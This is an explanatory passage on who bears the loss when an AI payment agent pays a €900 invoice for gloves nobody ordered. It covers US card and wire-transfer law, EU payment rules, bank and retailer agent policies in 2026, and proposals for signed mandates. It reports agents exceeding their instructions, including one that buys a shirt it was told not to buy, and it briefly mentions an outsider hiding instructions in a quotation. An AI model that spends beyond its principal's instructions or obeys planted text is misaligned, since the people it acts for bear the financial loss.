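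The agent had no actual authority to pay for gloves that nobody ordered. But if it has paid this supplier every month for a year, the practice has probably given the supplier reason to think the agent is authorized to pay. Regulation Z's commentary also makes a cardholder liable when someone they trusted with a card exceeds that person's authority, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. The practice would therefore probably owe the full $900.

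Consumers can also dispute a purchase if they never accepted the goods or the merchant failed to deliver them as agreed. The merchant usually bears that loss, according to Mondaq. The right to raise such a claim against the card issuer applies only to consumer credit, so the practice would have to rely on its card agreement.

### Business transfers and agreed security procedures

If the practice pays by bank transfer, the relevant law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. The main rule is in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, and the exceptions are in New Hampshire General Court's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. Together they work like this:

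1. If the practice authorised the payment, or the law of agency binds it anyway, the practice bears the loss.
2. If not, the payment can still bind the practice "whether or not authorized", provided that the practice and the bank had agreed a commercially reasonable security procedure.
3. The bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed the procedure, along with any recorded instruction from the practice that restricted payments.
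4. The practice can still escape by proving that the payment was not caused, even indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who got in through its own systems.

The practice would struggle at the fourth step. The manager is responsible for payments and set the agent to work, and so at least indirectly caused this payment. If an outsider had hidden instructions in the quotation, the bank could argue that the outsider got in through the practice's systems, and it does not matter whether the practice was at fault.

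The third step lets a customer make a spending limit legally binding on the bank. A €1,000 limit in the gateway restricts only the agent, but the customer can also send the bank a written instruction not to accept payments above that amount without approval. If the bank then sent €1,150 without the required approval, it could not rely on the security procedure to hold the practice liable for the unauthorised payment. The bank does not have to follow an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on.

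That instruction would not have stopped the €900 payment, which was within the limit, but an instruction to get a second person's approval for any payment above €500 would have.

A practice takes a risk if it accepts weaker payment security to accommodate its agent. Suppose the bank offers to confirm each payment with a code sent to the manager's phone, and the practice refuses because the agent can't answer the phone. If the code was a reasonable procedure and the practice agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under a weaker one, the law treats the weaker procedure as reasonable too.

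### The position in Europe

Under the European Union's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The practice could argue that it never consented to pay for the gloves, but the bank could reply that the agent consented using credentials the practice had supplied. Banks and business customers may also agree to drop some of the directive's protections, so the practice should check its contract.

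The replacement rules are nearly final. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote. The Paypers explains that the new regulation requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The current directive sets much the same deadline. Under either law, the dispute over the gloves would be about whether the payment was unauthorised.

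A new right to refunds covers consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but it would not help a business that paid a real supplier by mistake. More usefully, banks will have to provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the open-banking permissions they have given.

### Recovering the money from the supplier or the agent's provider

The practice's best chance of recovering the money is probably through the supplier. If the supplier has sent no gloves, it will normally return the €900 or credit it to the next bill. If it took the payment as acceptance of its quotation and shipped the gloves, it could argue that the agent had apparent authority to buy them. The practice might then recover the money only if the supplier agreed to take them back.

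A claim against the agent's provider is less certain. According to the Mondaq guide, existing payment law does not settle disputes between users and providers of agent payments, so courts have to apply general legal principles and examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In the guide's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and catch a connection. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

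The practice has a stronger case than the traveller because the manager stated the condition that the agent broke. But the provider's contract may limit what the practice can recover.

Card networks have begun to set their own requirements. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect the authority the user gave, and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules should protect a provider from network fines, but customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding their authority.

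### What signed mandates prove in a dispute

Suppose the practice had signed a mandate allowing payments of up to €1,000 to the glove supplier until Friday. Each party would have accurate records, but no single party's records would be enough to settle the dispute.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's instruction | The agent should pay only invoices that match orders | Whether the agent's software passed this on correctly |
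| The signed mandate | The practice allowed payments of this size to this supplier | Whether this payment was for something it wanted |
| The supplier's quotation | The goods and the price | Whether the practice accepted the offer |
| The bank's record | The amount, the account and the time | Whether anyone had ordered gloves |
| The practice's order file | It contains no order for gloves | Whether somebody ordered them by phone |

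Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy and the payment service has a valid charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task. Fixing this would require a signed record of the user, the agent and the task's limits, which the shop and the payment service could check before acting. The companies' records would also have to refer to one another, and any later changes to them would have to be detectable.

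The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the national standards institute to identify or develop ways of verifying a user's delegation. It would not expressly require evidence that links the records of different companies.

The practice could amend its mandate to require an order number for every payment. The €900 payment would then clearly fall outside the mandate, and the parties could focus on who had failed to check it.

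### How banks and shops treated outside agents in late 2026

Several large American banks moved to block or limit customers' AI agents without waiting for the law. Their immediate concern was that customers might give their bank passwords to Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that a bank has no separate record of what an agent does with a customer's password.

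| Company | Policy on outside agents | What customers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not act inside accounts | Share data such as balances through approved services |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Give some approved services limited, read-only access |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents that try to move money | Use read-only connections once Schwab finishes them |
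| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank may block particular tools | Use an agent at their own risk |

Bank of America restricted agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorise, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

Two of the banks also changed their contracts. From January 2027, JPMorgan Chase's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. The bank blocks outside agents, but under these terms the customer bears the loss if one gets through. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which summarises terms that took effect on 24 November, is worded more cautiously: requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". National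 Law Review interprets the agreement itself to mean that every transaction an agent starts is authorised.

The security concerns are reasonable, but the banks also have a commercial motive. Agents could move customers' idle money into accounts that pay more interest. The Paypers reports an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost three of the largest banks $47 billion a year. Evidence of harm was limited when the blocks began. Schwab was stopping only 10 to 20 attempts a week, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the activity that prompted the blocks.

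Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September and promoted its own shopping tools. In October, Walmart instead announced "Agent Profiles", which let customers register each agent separately. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200.

Walmart compared letting an agent make purchases to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Cardholders are generally liable when someone they trusted with a card overspends, so the comparison offers customers little reassurance. Walmart's returns policy may help more. It still applies when an agent orders the wrong thing, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*.

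### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Companies that provide agent payments can argue that clear mandates settle who is responsible. The customer chooses the limits and the provider enforces them, so a customer who agreed to a limit of €1,000 should not complain about a payment of €900. Without such a rule, customers could let an agent shop for them and then disown any purchase they regretted. Small merchants would struggle to protect themselves because, according to Mondaq, they often lack the bargaining power to shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract.

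Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". Wagman, a Harvard fellow who also founded an AI company, imagines an agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The flights are nonrefundable and on the wrong weekend, and the hotel is 40 minutes from the beach. The customer authorised every payment and every merchant delivered, but the holiday is not what they asked for. A signature can prove what limits the customer set, but not that the agent understood the request or acted in the customer's interest.

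The second point will matter more if agent providers start earning money from merchants. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it took no share of purchases, and the customer had to approve each one. Wagman expects both arrangements to change and wants enforceable rules requiring agents to serve their users and disclose paid influence.

Wagman also suggests settling liability in advance, for example by placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain fraud losses, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

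Under this approach, the practice would probably bear the loss on the gloves if it had built its own gateway without the check for an order number. If the provider had sold the agent as able to match invoices with orders, the provider should bear the loss, because it could have built that check once for all its customers.
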